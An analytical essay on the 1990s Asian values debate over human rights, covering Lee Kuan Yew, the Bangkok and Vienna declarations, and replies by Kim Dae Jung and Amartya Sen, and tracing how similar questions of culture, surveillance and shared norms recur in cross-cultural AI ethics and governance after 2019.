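# The Asian values debate and cross-cultural AI ethics and governance

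## The claim that Asia has its own standard of rights, 1991–1997

The Asian values debate was a dispute, most intense in the 1990s, over whether Western governments' conception of human rights suited Asian societies. Several Asian leaders argued that their societies value order, family and community above individual liberty and should therefore prioritize different rights, an argument that became known as "Asian values". Critics, many of them Asian, replied that the argument was wrong about Asia and served its rulers. Since about 2019, governments and scholars have been debating many of the same issues in relation to artificial intelligence: whether culture can justify AI surveillance, how countries with different traditions can agree on rules for AI, and whose values AI models should follow.

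Human rights are the rights a person holds simply by being human, whatever the local law grants. Universalism is the view that these rights bind every government, whatever the local culture. The United Nations proclaimed a list of them in 1948, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and in 1966 adopted two treaties to make such rights binding on the states that join. One treaty covers civil and political rights such as free speech, fair trial and voting, and the other covers economic and social rights such as education and subsistence. Civil and political rights mostly limit what a government may do to people, so a poor state can in principle honour them at once, while states that join the economic and social treaty agree to work towards its goals as their resources allow. The Singaporean legal scholar Simon Tay recalls in *Human Rights, Culture, and the Singapore Example* (1996) that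 Western and socialist governments quarrelled over the two sets of rights during the Cold War.

By the early 1990s, much of East Asia was rich or quickly becoming so. Singapore's output per head reached about 20,400 US dollars in 1994, second in Asia only to Japan's. The collapse of the Soviet Union had also removed the main reason for Washington and Beijing to overlook their differences. Bill Clinton had campaigned against "coddling dictators" after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. Bilahari Kausikan, a Singaporean diplomat, wrote a good part of his country's case. In *1990s 'Asian values' advocate Bilahari explains the real reason*, Kausikan (2014) recalls that Singapore feared the new president would build his China policy on human rights and unsettle the whole region. He says Singapore joined the argument to buy time and to give Washington "a broader target than just China". He was a participant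 recalling events two decades later, and his account explains Singapore's diplomacy better than it explains the ideas, which Singapore's leaders had been putting to their own citizens before Clinton ran for office.

### Singapore's case

In October 1988 Goh Chok Tong, then first deputy prime minister, told his party's youth wing that Singaporeans were drifting towards Western individualism, which would weaken the country's cohesion and growth. He wanted a national ideology. The Singapore Prime Minister's Office proposed five values to Parliament in its *White Paper on Shared Values* (1991). According to Singapore's National Library Board, some members worried that "consensus instead of contention" would discourage open disagreement, so Parliament changed "contention" to "conflict". Others thought the proposal gave the individual too little weight, so Parliament changed "regard" for the individual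 to "respect". The final values were nation before community and society before self, the family as society's basic unit, community support and respect for the individual, consensus instead of conflict, and racial and religious harmony. The drafting committee had deliberately left out democracy, as a political value, but accepted that individuals have rights, "not lightly encroached upon".

Goh complained that Singaporeans were ceasing to hold these values, and Singapore was then teaching them in civics lessons. The need to teach them is a reason to doubt that they simply describe what Singaporeans are like. Tay concluded that culture in Singapore was "plastic, moulded by politics", and that the official distance from the West came from "a will to differ".

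Kausikan took the case abroad in "Asia's Different Standard", a 1993 article in the American magazine *Foreign Policy*. In passages that Tay quotes, he contrasted the West's individualistic ethos and adversarial institutions with Asia's communitarian traditions and search for consensus. He also suggested that ordinary Asians were asking less for democracy than for "effective, efficient, and honest administrations able to provide security and basic needs". The human rights advocate Aryeh Neier replied in the same magazine that Kausikan mainly wanted to discredit foreign efforts against abuses by his own government and its allies.

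Kausikan's fuller statement, *An East Asian Approach to Human Rights* (1996), is more careful than its reputation suggests. He wrote that murder is murder anywhere and that no country claims torture as part of its heritage. He held that a hard core of rights binds everyone, while most other rights remain "essentially contested concepts". For the core, he proposed the rights that the treaty on civil and political rights forbids governments to suspend even in an emergency, with the right to development as a more controversial addition. The treaty's list includes life, freedom from torture and slavery, and freedom of conscience, but it leaves out free speech, assembly and the vote, which were most of what the two sides were arguing about.

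He leaves those to each country because its own people live with the consequences. If Singapore adopted American rules on speech and racial tension followed, no Western critic would rescue it, so "these are choices that Singaporeans must make for themselves". He argues that those who disagree can vote the government out. But in the same article he defends Singapore's conviction of Christopher Lingle, an American academic, for contempt of court. Lingle had written in a newspaper of regimes in the region that used "a compliant judiciary to bankrupt opposition politicians". The appeal to elections is weaker where a writer can be convicted for writing that courts are used against the opposition.

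In *An Asian Perspective on Human Rights and Freedom of the Press*, another Singaporean diplomat, Kishore Mahbubani (1993), compared poor countries to a leaky boat full of hungry passengers under a harsh captain. Well-fed onlookers climb aboard whenever the captain flogs someone, but push the passengers back when they swim for the bank. He noted that the Philippines had long had South-East Asia's freest press and the most trouble modernising, and that China was developing faster than India. He concluded that a developing society must succeed economically before it can have the freedoms of developed ones. Kausikan called that view "crude" and argued only that growth needs stability and sometimes firm government. So the two best-known diplomats of what Western writers called the "Singapore School" disagreed on whether rights had to wait for economic success. Mahbubani also said that there was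 no unified Asian view on the matter.

### Lee Kuan Yew and Mahathir Mohamad

The most famous text in the debate is *Culture Is Destiny* (1994), Fareed Zakaria's interview with Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister from 1959 to 1990, in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. Asked whether there was an Asian model, Lee began, "I don't think there is an Asian model as such." But he did believe that Eastern societies see the individual as part of a family, and the family as part of a clan and a wider society, and that government should not try to do what families do better. He described the extended family as a life raft when dynasties fall. By East Asians he meant Koreans, Japanese, Chinese and Vietnamese, and he saw Southeast Asia as a mix of Chinese and Indian influences. That definition leaves Malaysia and Indonesia outside the core of his theory, along with Singapore if it is classified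 by geography.

In a 1991 address that the Postcolonial Web quotes, Lee said that Asians want as much liberty as "is compatible with the interests of the community". He told Zakaria that government in China, Korea and Singapore would change without becoming American or British, and that he personally would give two votes to men over forty with families. The economic historian Eric Jones, in The National Interest's *Asia's Fate* (1994), cited Lee's estimate that China, India and Indonesia would need ninety years to learn to handle modernity, and South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore perhaps thirty. That timetable is hard to reconcile with a deep and lasting difference of culture. Zakaria added after the interview that if Confucianism explains East Asia's boom, it ought also to explain the four centuries of stagnation before it.

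Writers usually pair Lee with Mahathir Mohamad, Malaysia's prime minister from 1981 to 2003. Both men disliked Western permissiveness and lectures, but Lee argued mainly from culture and social order, while Mahathir argued from power. Lee told Zakaria that Singapore would have stayed backward without the West's good points to guide it, but he asked Americans not to "foist their system indiscriminately" on societies where it would fail. Mahathir said that if there was to be an Asia Watch, there should also be a Europe Watch, an America Watch and an Australia Watch. In 1997 he went further than Lee had in the interview and called for a review of the Universal Declaration, arguing that the great powers of 1948 had framed it without understanding what poor countries need.

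The complaint has some force, since Malaysia, like many other current UN members, was not yet an independent state in 1948. But Malaysia had joined its neighbours in reaffirming the Universal Declaration's principles four years earlier. Mahathir wanted to reopen the document, while Kausikan had wanted room to interpret it.

### Lee's urine test

Lee gave Zakaria one worked example, drug policy, which he said captured the whole difference between America and Singapore. The United States fights drugs at the source by paying for helicopters and defoliants abroad, and it once captured Panama's ruler and tried him in Florida. Singapore, a city-state, cannot go into Burma after warlords, so it passed a law that lets any police or customs officer who sees someone behaving suspiciously, and suspects drugs, require a urine sample. Anyone who tests positive goes straight into treatment, whereas in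 America, Lee said, the person would sue.

Lee said the policy would reduce addiction and make the city more orderly. Singapore might not solve its drug problem, he said, but would "lessen it considerably". He also thought the policy increased freedom, because people could enjoy their freedoms only in an ordered state. The policy mainly reduces privacy, both for drug users and for anyone an officer wrongly suspects. The treatment also affects liberty and the right to a fair trial, since by Lee's account no judge hears the case between the test and the treatment.

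Lee cited Colin Powell, who had said as chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff that the American military tests recruits in the same way. The comparison is weaker than Lee thought because recruits agree to testing when they sign up, as he himself pointed out, and a man walking home has not agreed to it. One could reply that citizens consent by re-electing the government that passed the law, though a vote for a party is weak consent to a search. Lee also gave no figures. Even a clear fall in drug use would not show what the urine tests had contributed, because Singapore also executed drug traffickers in those years, including the Dutchman Johannes van Damme, whose case Kausikan discusses.

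Nothing in the example is specific to Asia. The argument requires only a drug problem, a state that cannot reach the suppliers, and a belief that order comes first, so if it is sound, it also applies outside Asia. Lee even recommended the method to Americans.

### Bangkok and Vienna

In the spring of 1993, 34 governments, from Cyprus to Samoa, put the argument into a diplomatic declaration. They met in Bangkok to agree on an Asian position before the UN World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna that June, the first in 25 years. Their text, the United Nations' *Final Declaration of the Regional Meeting for Asia* (1993), is usually called the Bangkok Declaration.

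In paragraph 7 of the Bangkok Declaration, the governments stress the "universality, objectivity and non-selectivity" of all human rights and add that nothing can justify violating them. The same paragraph warns against double standards and politicisation. Pat Walsh (1993), in *Report on the Bangkok Preparatory Meetings*, written for an Australian aid council, read this as redefining universality to hit back at critics. The charge of double standards had some basis. Mahbubani pointed out that Western governments imposed sanctions on Myanmar after its rulers overturned an election in 1990, but took no action against Algeria when its rulers did the same in 1992.

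The controversy was over paragraph 8, in which the governments wrote that human rights are "universal in nature" but that states must consider them within an evolving process of norm-setting, "bearing in mind the significance of national and regional particularities" and of different historical, cultural and religious backgrounds. The wording allows both a mild reading, in which every country accepts the same rights but varies in how it applies them, and a strong reading, in which local tradition can narrow the rights themselves. Kausikan, who helped draft the paragraph as a compromise between countries such as Japan and South Korea and countries such as China and Iran, has always called it a simple statement of fact. That is true on the mild reading, but a government that wanted the strong reading could sign it just as readily.

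In paragraphs 4 and 5, the governments more bluntly discourage any attempt to make development aid conditional on human rights, and reject the use of human rights "as an instrument of political pressure". Walsh called the declaration "more a manifesto about states rights than human rights". Japan, then the world's largest donor, dissented and told the meeting twice that human rights would count in its decisions on aid. The declaration does not mention family, discipline or putting the community before the individual, and in paragraph 10 the governments ask for equal emphasis on all categories of rights rather than ranking them. China, India, Iran, Japan and Fiji were unlikely to agree on a list of Asian values, but most of them could agree to oppose foreign interference.

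A few days earlier, some 240 Asians from 110 non-governmental organisations had met in the same city and drawn up a counter-declaration, which the United Nations circulated as the *Bangkok NGO Declaration on Human Rights* (1993). They too praised the wisdom of Asia-Pacific cultures, but concluded that universal standards are "rooted in many cultures", so practices that violate them, including violations of women's rights, "must not be tolerated". They added that speaking up for rights does not encroach on national sovereignty.

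The activists and the governments also argued about whether economic needs should come before political freedom. Indonesia's delegate asked how an illiterate person could express opinions freely. Clarence Dias, of a law and development centre in New York, replied that people who accept bread now and freedom later may end up with neither. The activists also disagreed among themselves. Chandra Muzaffar, from Malaysia, accused some groups of betraying the cause by caring only about civil and political rights. The activists were not a representative sample of Asian opinion, but their meeting made it harder for officials to claim that Asians shared a single view.

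In a tense debate in Vienna, Singapore's foreign minister warned against a universalism that would "deny or mask the reality of diversity", in a speech published by the Nippon Foundation. Warren Christopher, the US secretary of state, refused to let cultural relativism become "the last refuge of repression". The delegates nevertheless agreed on a common text, the United Nations' *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993). Its paragraph 5 keeps the Bangkok phrase about particularities and backgrounds almost word for word but reverses the structure of the sentence. The Bangkok text had put universality in the "while" clause and the particularities in the main clause. Paragraph 5 puts the particularities in the "while" clause, and its main clause gives states a duty to protect all human rights "regardless of their political, economic and cultural systems". A government can still cite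 its history, but not as an excuse for failing to meet that duty.

The delegates answered the Bangkok Declaration on two further points. In paragraph 4 they called the protection of human rights "a legitimate concern of the international community", and in paragraph 10 they said that lack of development may not be used to justify restricting rights.

### Four claims that come apart

The Asian values case contains four claims, and its advocates moved between them without distinguishing them. The descriptive claim is that Asians rank values differently from Westerners. The causal claim is that strong government brings growth and order. The normative claim is that rights should therefore be ranked differently in Asia. The claim about standing is that outsiders may not press Asian countries on rights. Any one of these claims could be true while the other three are false, although the "therefore"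 makes them seem to follow from one another.

Even if most people in some Asian country put family and order ahead of free speech, which the South Korean dissident Kim Dae Jung disputed in 1994, the country's economic growth may have come from schooling and exports rather than authoritarian rule. The government would still not be justified in jailing the minority who disagree, since rights exist in large part to protect people from majorities, and foreigners could still object to the jailing.

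Mahbubani believed that authoritarian rule sped up growth in Taiwan and South Korea. The economist Amartya Sen later named this claim the Lee hypothesis and thought it rested on "very selective information". Even if the claim were true, it would not show that Asia has its own standard of rights. Taiwanese and Koreans might still have wanted liberty as much as the French did, the growth might not have been worth the political prisoners, and outsiders might have been right to say so. The link between authoritarian rule and growth would also not be limited to Asia. Mahbubani himself praised Peru's President Fujimori for suspending parliamentary rule.

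The normative claim can also stand by itself, on grounds that have little to do with values or growth. Mahbubani described how Indian media held back pictures of the destruction of a mosque at Ayodhya, while foreign channels broadcast them in India and riots followed. If news footage can set off killings, a country may have good reason to put safety above press freedom in such cases. This could hold even if its people value a free press as much as Americans do, even if strong governments generally bring neither growth nor calm, and even if foreigners are entitled to question each decision to restrict the press.

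Mahathir could have been right about who had standing to criticize and wrong about everything else. A government that sanctions one oppressor and trades with another may have lost its right to lecture, and people who will not bear the consequences of a reform should perhaps be slow to demand it. But neither point makes a prisoner's complaint false, and both apply only to outsiders. The Filipinos, Thais and Malaysians who signed the counter-declaration in Bangkok were making demands of their own governments.

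## The replies from Kim Dae Jung, Amartya Sen and others, 1994–1999

### Kim Dae Jung's answer to Lee

A South Korean military court sentenced the opposition leader Kim Dae Jung to death in 1980. He survived, and by 1994 he had lost three presidential elections. In *Is Culture Destiny?*, Kim (1994) replied to Lee Kuan Yew's interview in the journal that had published it. He mainly disputed the descriptive claim that Asians rank values differently, and he called Lee's view of Asian culture "self-serving".

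Kim relied most on the Chinese philosopher Mencius. Almost two thousand years before John Locke, Mencius taught that heaven gives a king his mandate on condition that he governs for the people's good, and that the people may overthrow him if he does not. The Korean religion Tonghak went further, teaching that "man is heaven", and in 1894 its ideas inspired nearly half a million peasants to revolt. Kim also pointed out that Chinese and Korean states chose officials by examination, kept boards of censors to check the monarch, and taught scholars that they had a duty to protest when the monarch erred.

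This history is weaker evidence than Kim claimed. He himself wrote that the examination candidates came from an aristocracy that made up little more than a tenth of the population. He praised the Qin dynasty for the rule of law, though in Chinese tradition its founder is known for burning books. None of these arrangements let subjects remove a ruler without a revolt, and Kim granted that Europe invented elections. But he wrote that free markets had also come from the West, and that Singapore had prospered with them. This is a better answer to Lee than the appeal to Mencius, because it would hold even if Asia had no democratic philosophers.

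Kim also disputed Lee's claim that Eastern governments leave to families what families do best. South Korea made every household attend a monthly neighbourhood meeting to hear government directives, and Singapore regulated chewing gum, spitting, smoking and littering. If families kept order as well as Lee said, Singapore would not need such an intrusive state. The urine test Lee described supports Kim's point. Lee could have answered that the state was protecting families from the drugs and disorder of modern cities, but then the reason for strong government would be city life, which is not unique to Asia.

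Kim predicted that democracy would take root throughout Asia around 2000 and flourish by 2025, because economies built on information need free citizens. He named eleven countries that had practised democracy or were moving towards it. The American organisation Freedom House, which grades countries on political rights and civil liberties, rated four of them free in *Freedom in the World 2025*: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Mongolia. It rated India, Pakistan, the Philippines, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka partly free, and Thailand and Myanmar not free. Kim's prediction therefore held for only four of the eleven. He was also wrong that a modern economy leaves no alternative to democracy, since China has built one of the world's most advanced technology industries under one-party rule.

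Kim's failed prediction gives little support to Lee's argument, though. Kim had written that the biggest obstacle to democracy in Asia was its authoritarian rulers, and events in Myanmar and Thailand fit that claim. Myanmar's voters gave Aung San Suu Kyi's party a landslide in 2020, and the army seized power three months later. In Thailand's 2023 election, the party that promised to curb the army won the most seats, but senators appointed by the former junta kept its leader out of office. The Philippines fits less well, because its voters elected Rodrigo Duterte in 2016 after he promised to kill drug dealers, and he stayed popular while the police killed thousands.

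### The Lee hypothesis

Amartya Sen gave the fullest reply in a New York lecture, *Human Rights and Asian Values* (Sen, 1997). He began with the Lee hypothesis, that authoritarian rule promotes economic growth. Its supporters compared South Korea, Singapore and China with freer countries that grew more slowly, such as India and Jamaica. Sen replied that one could as easily cite Botswana, a democracy and one of the fastest-growing economies in the world. Statistical studies had found effects of political rights on growth ranging from weakly negative to strongly positive, and he thought it hard to rule out that there was no effect at all.

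Economists broadly agreed that East Asia had grown rich through open competition, exports, mass schooling, land reform and public incentives for investment. Sen saw nothing in this list that required authoritarian rule. A defender of such rule could reply that a policy may be compatible with democracy and still be easier to impose without it. Taiwan's rulers, for example, took land from landlords who had no say in government, while landlords in the Philippine Congress weakened successive land reforms.

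*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) later tested the question with much more data, covering 175 countries and 122 transitions to democracy from 1960 to 2010. Because countries often become democracies during a slump, which makes a simple before-and-after comparison misleading, the study accounted for each country's recent economic path and lasting characteristics. It found that a country that became democratic had about 20 percent higher output per head 25 years later than it would otherwise have had, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. This effect is modest and in the opposite direction from the Lee hypothesis.

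Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness*, reanalysed the same data but let the effect vary by country, and the average gain fell to about 10 percent. Some of the 2019 estimates also lost statistical significance when he left out between 3 and 7 percent of the observations. Rossignoli (2019), in *Does democracy cause growth*, pooled the published studies and found a positive effect that varied by region and decade and was about a third as large as that of education and skills.

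The best evidence for Lee comes from Narita and Sudo (2021), in *The Curse of Democracy*. They estimated that between 2001 and 2019, an increase in democracy equal to the gap between Mexico and Denmark cut growth by about 2 percentage points a year. To test whether democracy caused the slower growth, they used historical facts that helped determine how democratic a country became, such as how many early European settlers died there and how many people now speak a European language. The method works only if those facts affect growth only through their effect on democracy, and Narita and Sudo concede that none of them is ideal. Even if their result is right, it gives little support to what Lee said in 1994, because they found no such pattern in the 1980s and 1990s. Their result for the new century also conflicts with *Democracy in decline* (2025), which reports that countries whose democracies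 broke down between 1999 and 2023 suffered an economic loss.

Campos (2026), in *The Political U*, divides governments into democracies, autocracies and hybrids, and finds that hybrids have about 20 percent lower output per head than either of the others. This is close to Sen's guess of no overall difference between democracy and autocracy. All these figures are averages, so they cannot show how Singapore would have grown under a freer government. But a few successful autocracies are not enough evidence to justify restricting rights for the sake of growth.

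Sen's other economic argument was that democracy helps prevent disasters. He said no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, whereas between 23 and 30 million people died in China's famine of 1958 to 1961. Newspapers report hunger early, and a government that faces voters has to act. The argument applies better to sudden catastrophes than to chronic deprivation. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Sen and Jean Drèze had calculated that because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, India had more excess deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had caused.

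### Liberty in Asian texts

Sen also questioned the descriptive claim. Asia holds about 60 percent of humanity, and he doubted that any values set all those people apart from everyone else. Even single countries are hard to label. According to the almanac he used, Japan's 124 million people included 112 million Shintoists and 93 million Buddhists, because many people practise both religions. But he admitted that diverse societies can still have one thing in common, so he had to ask whether Asian traditions share a distrust of liberty.

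Sen split the modern idea of liberty into two parts. The first is that personal freedom matters, at least for the people who count in a society, and the second is that everyone counts and should have the same freedom. Aristotle defended freedom for free men but left out women and slaves. In Sen's view, nobody in Europe or Asia championed political freedom in its modern form before the Enlightenment. He therefore considered it unfair to compare modern Europe with ancient China, and argued that historians should look for the separate parts in each tradition.

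Sen found both parts in India. Kautilya, a royal minister of the fourth century BC, prescribed penalties for forcing upper-class people into bondage but accepted the slavery of those already enslaved, much as Aristotle did. The emperor Ashoka, horrified by the slaughter in his own conquest of Kalinga, used stone inscriptions to ask people to honour one another's sects, and extended this tolerance to everyone, including forest tribes. The Mughal emperor Akbar decreed in the 1590s that no man should be interfered with on account of religion, while the Inquisition was active in Europe. Under the same decree, however, a young Hindu woman who left home for a Muslim lover would be returned to her father by force.

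Sen also questioned the authoritarian reading of Confucius, who advised a disciple to tell his prince "the truth even if it offends him". When a governor praised a man for denouncing his father over a stolen sheep, Confucius replied that in his country honest fathers and sons cover up for each other. That story fits poorly with Singapore's official values, which emphasise both family and nation but put the nation first.

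Sen did not claim that any of these men was a democrat. Ashoka and Akbar were absolute rulers who granted tolerance as a favour, and Akbar's great-grandson Aurangzeb later withdrew much of it. C. O. Khong, whose paper appears in Inoguchi and Newman's *"Asian Values" and Democracy in Asia* (1997), described a similar limit on the duty to remonstrate. Chinese schoolchildren learn about Hai Rui, an official who bought his own coffin before he criticised the emperor. The moral is that an educated man must correct the ruler he serves, but this does not give a shopkeeper the right to criticise anyone.

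The old texts Sen cites refute the claim that liberty is alien to Asia, but they do not show whether most Asians today would put order first. A defender of Asian values can fairly object that such texts record what a few thinkers wrote, not what people in Seoul or Jakarta prioritise now. The same objection applies to Lee, who also appealed to an inherited culture. Khong pointed out that ordinary people do not read Confucius. In his account, their everyday Confucianism consists of respect for family and schooling and wariness of the state.

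### What Asians told pollsters

In 1994 the American researcher David Hitchcock asked about 100 specialists and opinion leaders in East Asia which values people in their countries considered critically important, and asked Americans the same question. By his account in Inoguchi and Newman's volume, 71 percent of the East Asians chose an orderly society, compared with 11 percent of the Americans. Only 32 percent of the East Asians chose personal freedom and 29 percent chose individual rights, compared with 82 and 78 percent of the Americans. Yet freedom of expression and the accountability of officials were among the top six social values for both groups. When he asked about practices of government in 1996, the East Asians ranked open elections second, behind fair wages.

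Hitchcock called his polls informal and unscientific. His respondents were members of an elite guessing what their compatriots thought, at a time when politicians were telling them what Asians believed. The political scientist Donald Emmerson used a better source, the World Values Survey of 1990, in which pollsters questioned ordinary people in China, India, Japan, South Korea and eighteen Western countries. According to the Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996), he tentatively concluded that Asian respondents gave "somewhat higher priority to order" and somewhat lower to participation and freedom.

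Respondents had to rank four aims: keeping order, giving people more say, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech. Critics at a workshop where Emmerson presented his findings called this a false choice, since people can hardly fight rising prices by keeping silent. Emmerson answered that Asians themselves had claimed to prefer order to freedom, so it was fair to offer them the choice. But a government that relies on the survey needs to show that people agreed to give up free speech, and ranking order above free speech does not mean agreeing to give it up.

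Later analyses were more critical of the descriptive claim. The political scientist So Young Kim tested it against value surveys in *Do Asian Values Exist?* (2010) and found that the evidence contradicts the cultural defence of authoritarian rule. In *The Asian Values Thesis Revisited* (2011), Christian Welzel found that as Asians become richer and better educated, they attach more importance to personal choice, as Westerners do. The difference Emmerson found was therefore probably real but moderate, and some of it may reflect income and schooling more than lasting cultural differences.

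### Agreeing on rights for different reasons

Sen argued that human rights belong to people as human beings, so a foreigner needs no permission from a repressive government to help its victims. He added that nobody has a duty "to roam the four corners of the earth" looking for liberties to protect. Asian activists took a similar position on 17 May 1998 in Kwangju, where South Korean troops had crushed a democratic uprising 18 years before. In their Asian Human Rights Charter (included in HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Our Common Humanity*, 1998), they called Asian values "a thin disguise" for authoritarianism and denied that sovereignty excuses a state from international norms. They also condemned the "selective chastisement" of particular states, which Mahathir had complained about too.

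Several scholars sought a middle position on the normative claim that rights should be ranked differently in Asia. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor proposed one in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1999). He started from John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which groups agree on norms but justify them from different moral or religious beliefs. A Catholic may support religious freedom because faith must be voluntary, and an atheist because the state should not interfere in belief. Such an agreement is more stable than a truce because each side has its own reason to keep the agreement, even after becoming strong enough to win.

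Taylor extended Rawls's idea from the citizens of one democracy to whole civilisations by separating a norm from the philosophy behind it and from the law that enforces it. His main example was a group of reforming Buddhists in Thailand. They supported democracy and human rights because Buddhism teaches that each person must seek enlightenment for himself and forbids violence. They did not need the Western picture of an individual who holds claims against others.

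The overlap does not cover every norm. One of those Buddhists, Sulak Sivaraksa, wrote in a paper that the Carnegie Council summarises that Thais place reverence for their king above an absolute right to free speech, so the state may punish insults to him. Here the two sides disagree about the norm itself, so letting each side justify the norm in its own way cannot resolve the dispute. Taylor accepted that on some questions, such as the equality of women, people would have to reinterpret their own traditions before they could agree.

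Jack Donnelly, an American political scientist, proposed firmer limits, most fully in *The Relative Universality of Human Rights* (2007). He held that the basic concept of each right is universal, but that countries may differ somewhat in how they interpret it and more in how they put it into practice. All countries must let citizens take part in government, for example, but they can choose their own electoral systems. He also denied that the idea of human rights is ancient in any society. A king might have owed good government to heaven or to the Christian God, but his subjects had no right to it. Everyone now needs human rights, Donnelly argued, because modern states and markets threaten people everywhere.

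If that is correct, Kim and Sen did not need the ancient texts they cited, and a government cannot justifiably adopt the modern state while refusing the protections against it. The Japanese lawyer Yasuaki Onuma had already called that refusal "an arbitrary and convenient selection of modernity". Lee could still dispute that rights are the best protection, since he trusted strong families and honest officials more.

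Two philosophers in Hong Kong tried to justify rights on Confucian grounds. Joseph Chan argued in *A Confucian Perspective on Human Rights for Contemporary China* (1999) that people should settle conflicts through affection and mediation where they can, and that rights protect them when relationships fail. He defended free speech as a way to correct rulers and mistaken beliefs, which gives weaker protection to speech that serves neither purpose, such as pornography. Daniel A. Bell departed further from Western practice in *East Meets West* (2000), proposing a second chamber of parliament with members chosen by examination.

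Chan and Bell offer better versions of the normative claim than the politicians did, because they give reasons that citizens can contest. Neither man's argument justifies jailing the government's critics, and a Confucian who believes in remonstrance needs those critics to be free. But many citizens are not Confucians, and Inoguchi and Newman note that Singapore dropped its policy of state Confucianism partly because of the sensitivities of its non-Chinese citizens.

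### The financial crisis of 1997–98

In July 1997 Thailand ran out of reserves to defend its currency and let it fall. The crisis spread to Indonesia, Malaysia and South Korea, and Indonesia's economy shrank by about 13 percent the following year. Close ties between families, firms and officials, which admirers had counted among Asia's strengths, now looked like nepotism. Few people publicly affirmed Asian values after that, according to the Carnegie Council's *The "Singapore School" of Asian Values* (2016). The Singaporean diplomat Tommy Koh conceded that nepotism and corruption had to end. Lee said in 1999 that he had always meant Confucian values rather than Asian ones.

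The crisis discredited the argument that Asia's growth proved the worth of its values, because anyone who credited culture with the boom now had to explain why it was not also to blame for the crash. But it did not show whether the Lee hypothesis was right. Thailand and South Korea had elected governments when the crisis struck, while authoritarian China kept growing by more than 7 percent a year and Singapore suffered only a mild recession. Short-term foreign debt and fixed exchange rates are a better explanation than type of government for which countries were hit. The crash also did not erase the decades of growth before it, and by 1999 South Korea was producing more than it had before the crisis.

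The crisis had even less bearing on which rights should come first or who may criticise. If anything, it strengthened resentment of outsiders, because the International Monetary Fund attached strict conditions to its rescue loans. Mahathir refused the loans and restricted the movement of capital in 1998, and Malaysia still recovered.

The best evidence from the crisis concerns a different argument of Sen's, that people may not miss democracy in good times but need it when things go wrong. In December 1997, with their economy in crisis, South Koreans voted out the governing party and elected Kim Dae Jung president. Indonesians could not vote out Suharto, who had ruled for three decades. He resigned in May 1998, after riots that killed more than a thousand people.

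## Culture in disputes over AI surveillance and AI governance, 2019–2026

Few politicians defended Asian values by that name after the financial crisis, but the contrast between Asian and Western approaches returned in discussions of AI. At a roundtable on AI governance in Asia, one speaker suggested that an Asian approach "might be vastly different from a Western approach based on rights" (Singapore Management University, 2020). Kausikan had drawn much the same contrast in 1993. The speaker wanted regulators to write in terms that people in different places could identify with, and he was not defending surveillance.

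### Misunderstanding and disagreement

Researchers in Britain and China doubted that such contrasts explained as much as people thought. In July 2019 they held a two-day workshop on trust between cultures with scholars from universities including Cambridge, Hong Kong, Peking, Fudan and Keio. Participants could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it. Several knew of meetings on the geopolitics of Chinese AI that had excluded Chinese participants.

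In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues drew on the workshop to argue that people often underestimate how much misunderstandings, relative to fundamental disagreements, undermine trust between East Asia and the West. They granted that deep disagreements remain, for instance over the relationship between the individual, society and the state, but they wanted to clear up the misunderstandings first so that the real disagreements would be easier to identify.

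Western writers often assume that Chinese people care little about privacy and that China regulates it loosely. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, who used privacy as one example of misunderstanding, thought this view out of date. In 2019 China's Ministry of Public Security investigated 683 apps and banned 100 for failing to protect personal data. Chinese observers also mistakenly treated the United States as the whole West, although European privacy law differs considerably from American law.

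China strengthened its legal protection of personal data in 2021. A court ordered a safari park in Hangzhou to delete the face and fingerprint data of Guo Bing, a law lecturer who had objected to face scans at the gate, and in November the country's first general law on personal information took effect. But these measures mainly restrain companies. The law allows cameras that identify people in public places where public security requires them, and in a one-party state the government decides what public security requires. A government can protect its citizens' data from companies while still watching them itself, and it may gain support by doing so.

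Their other main example was China's social credit system, which many people in the West thought gave each of 1.4 billion citizens a single score. It was a collection of separate schemes. Financial institutions gave most of the scores, and many of the measures targeted problems such as fraud and corruption in local government. The correction is right, but it removes only part of the worry, because people's movements can be restricted without a score. Chinese courts keep a blacklist of people who have not obeyed judgments, usually orders to pay a debt, and bar them from planes and high-speed trains.

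Translation also caused misunderstanding. China's 2017 AI plan set the goal of becoming "a primary AI innovation center of the world" by 2030. Some English versions rendered this as "the world's primary AI innovation center", and Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, took it to mean that China planned to dominate the industry.

Misunderstanding explains much less of the mistrust over Xinjiang, the region in western China where police have used AI to track the mostly Muslim Uighurs. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues mention that tracking only as one possible cause of mistrust. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that the Xinjiang police used, and found that it flagged people for behavior such as using too much electricity or avoiding their own front door. This better information justifiably deepened the mistrust. The scholars at the workshop also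 had more reason than most people to blame misunderstanding, since they had come to cooperate.

### Shared rules, different reasons

For the disagreements that remain, ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues drew on the work of the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He coined the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for agreement on a particular case or rule among people who disagree about the underlying principles. Two judges may both find a police search unlawful, one because it violated the suspect's property and the other because it violated his dignity, and they can decide the case without agreeing on the reason. Similarly, governments could agree on a rule for automated weapons without first agreeing on what individuals owe to society.

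The 2020 paper also recommended aiming for an overlapping consensus, using Charles Taylor's example of Buddhists who support human rights. Taylor had offered the example as a reply to claims made in the Asian values debate, but the paper does not mention that debate.

The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong had objected in 2009 that norms which every culture can justify in its own way may become too thin to have any moral content. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accepted that norms that empty would be worrying, as would an agreement in which one culture used practical arguments to force its values on the others. But they replied that a norm becomes more robust when several philosophies support it, as they believed had happened with human rights.

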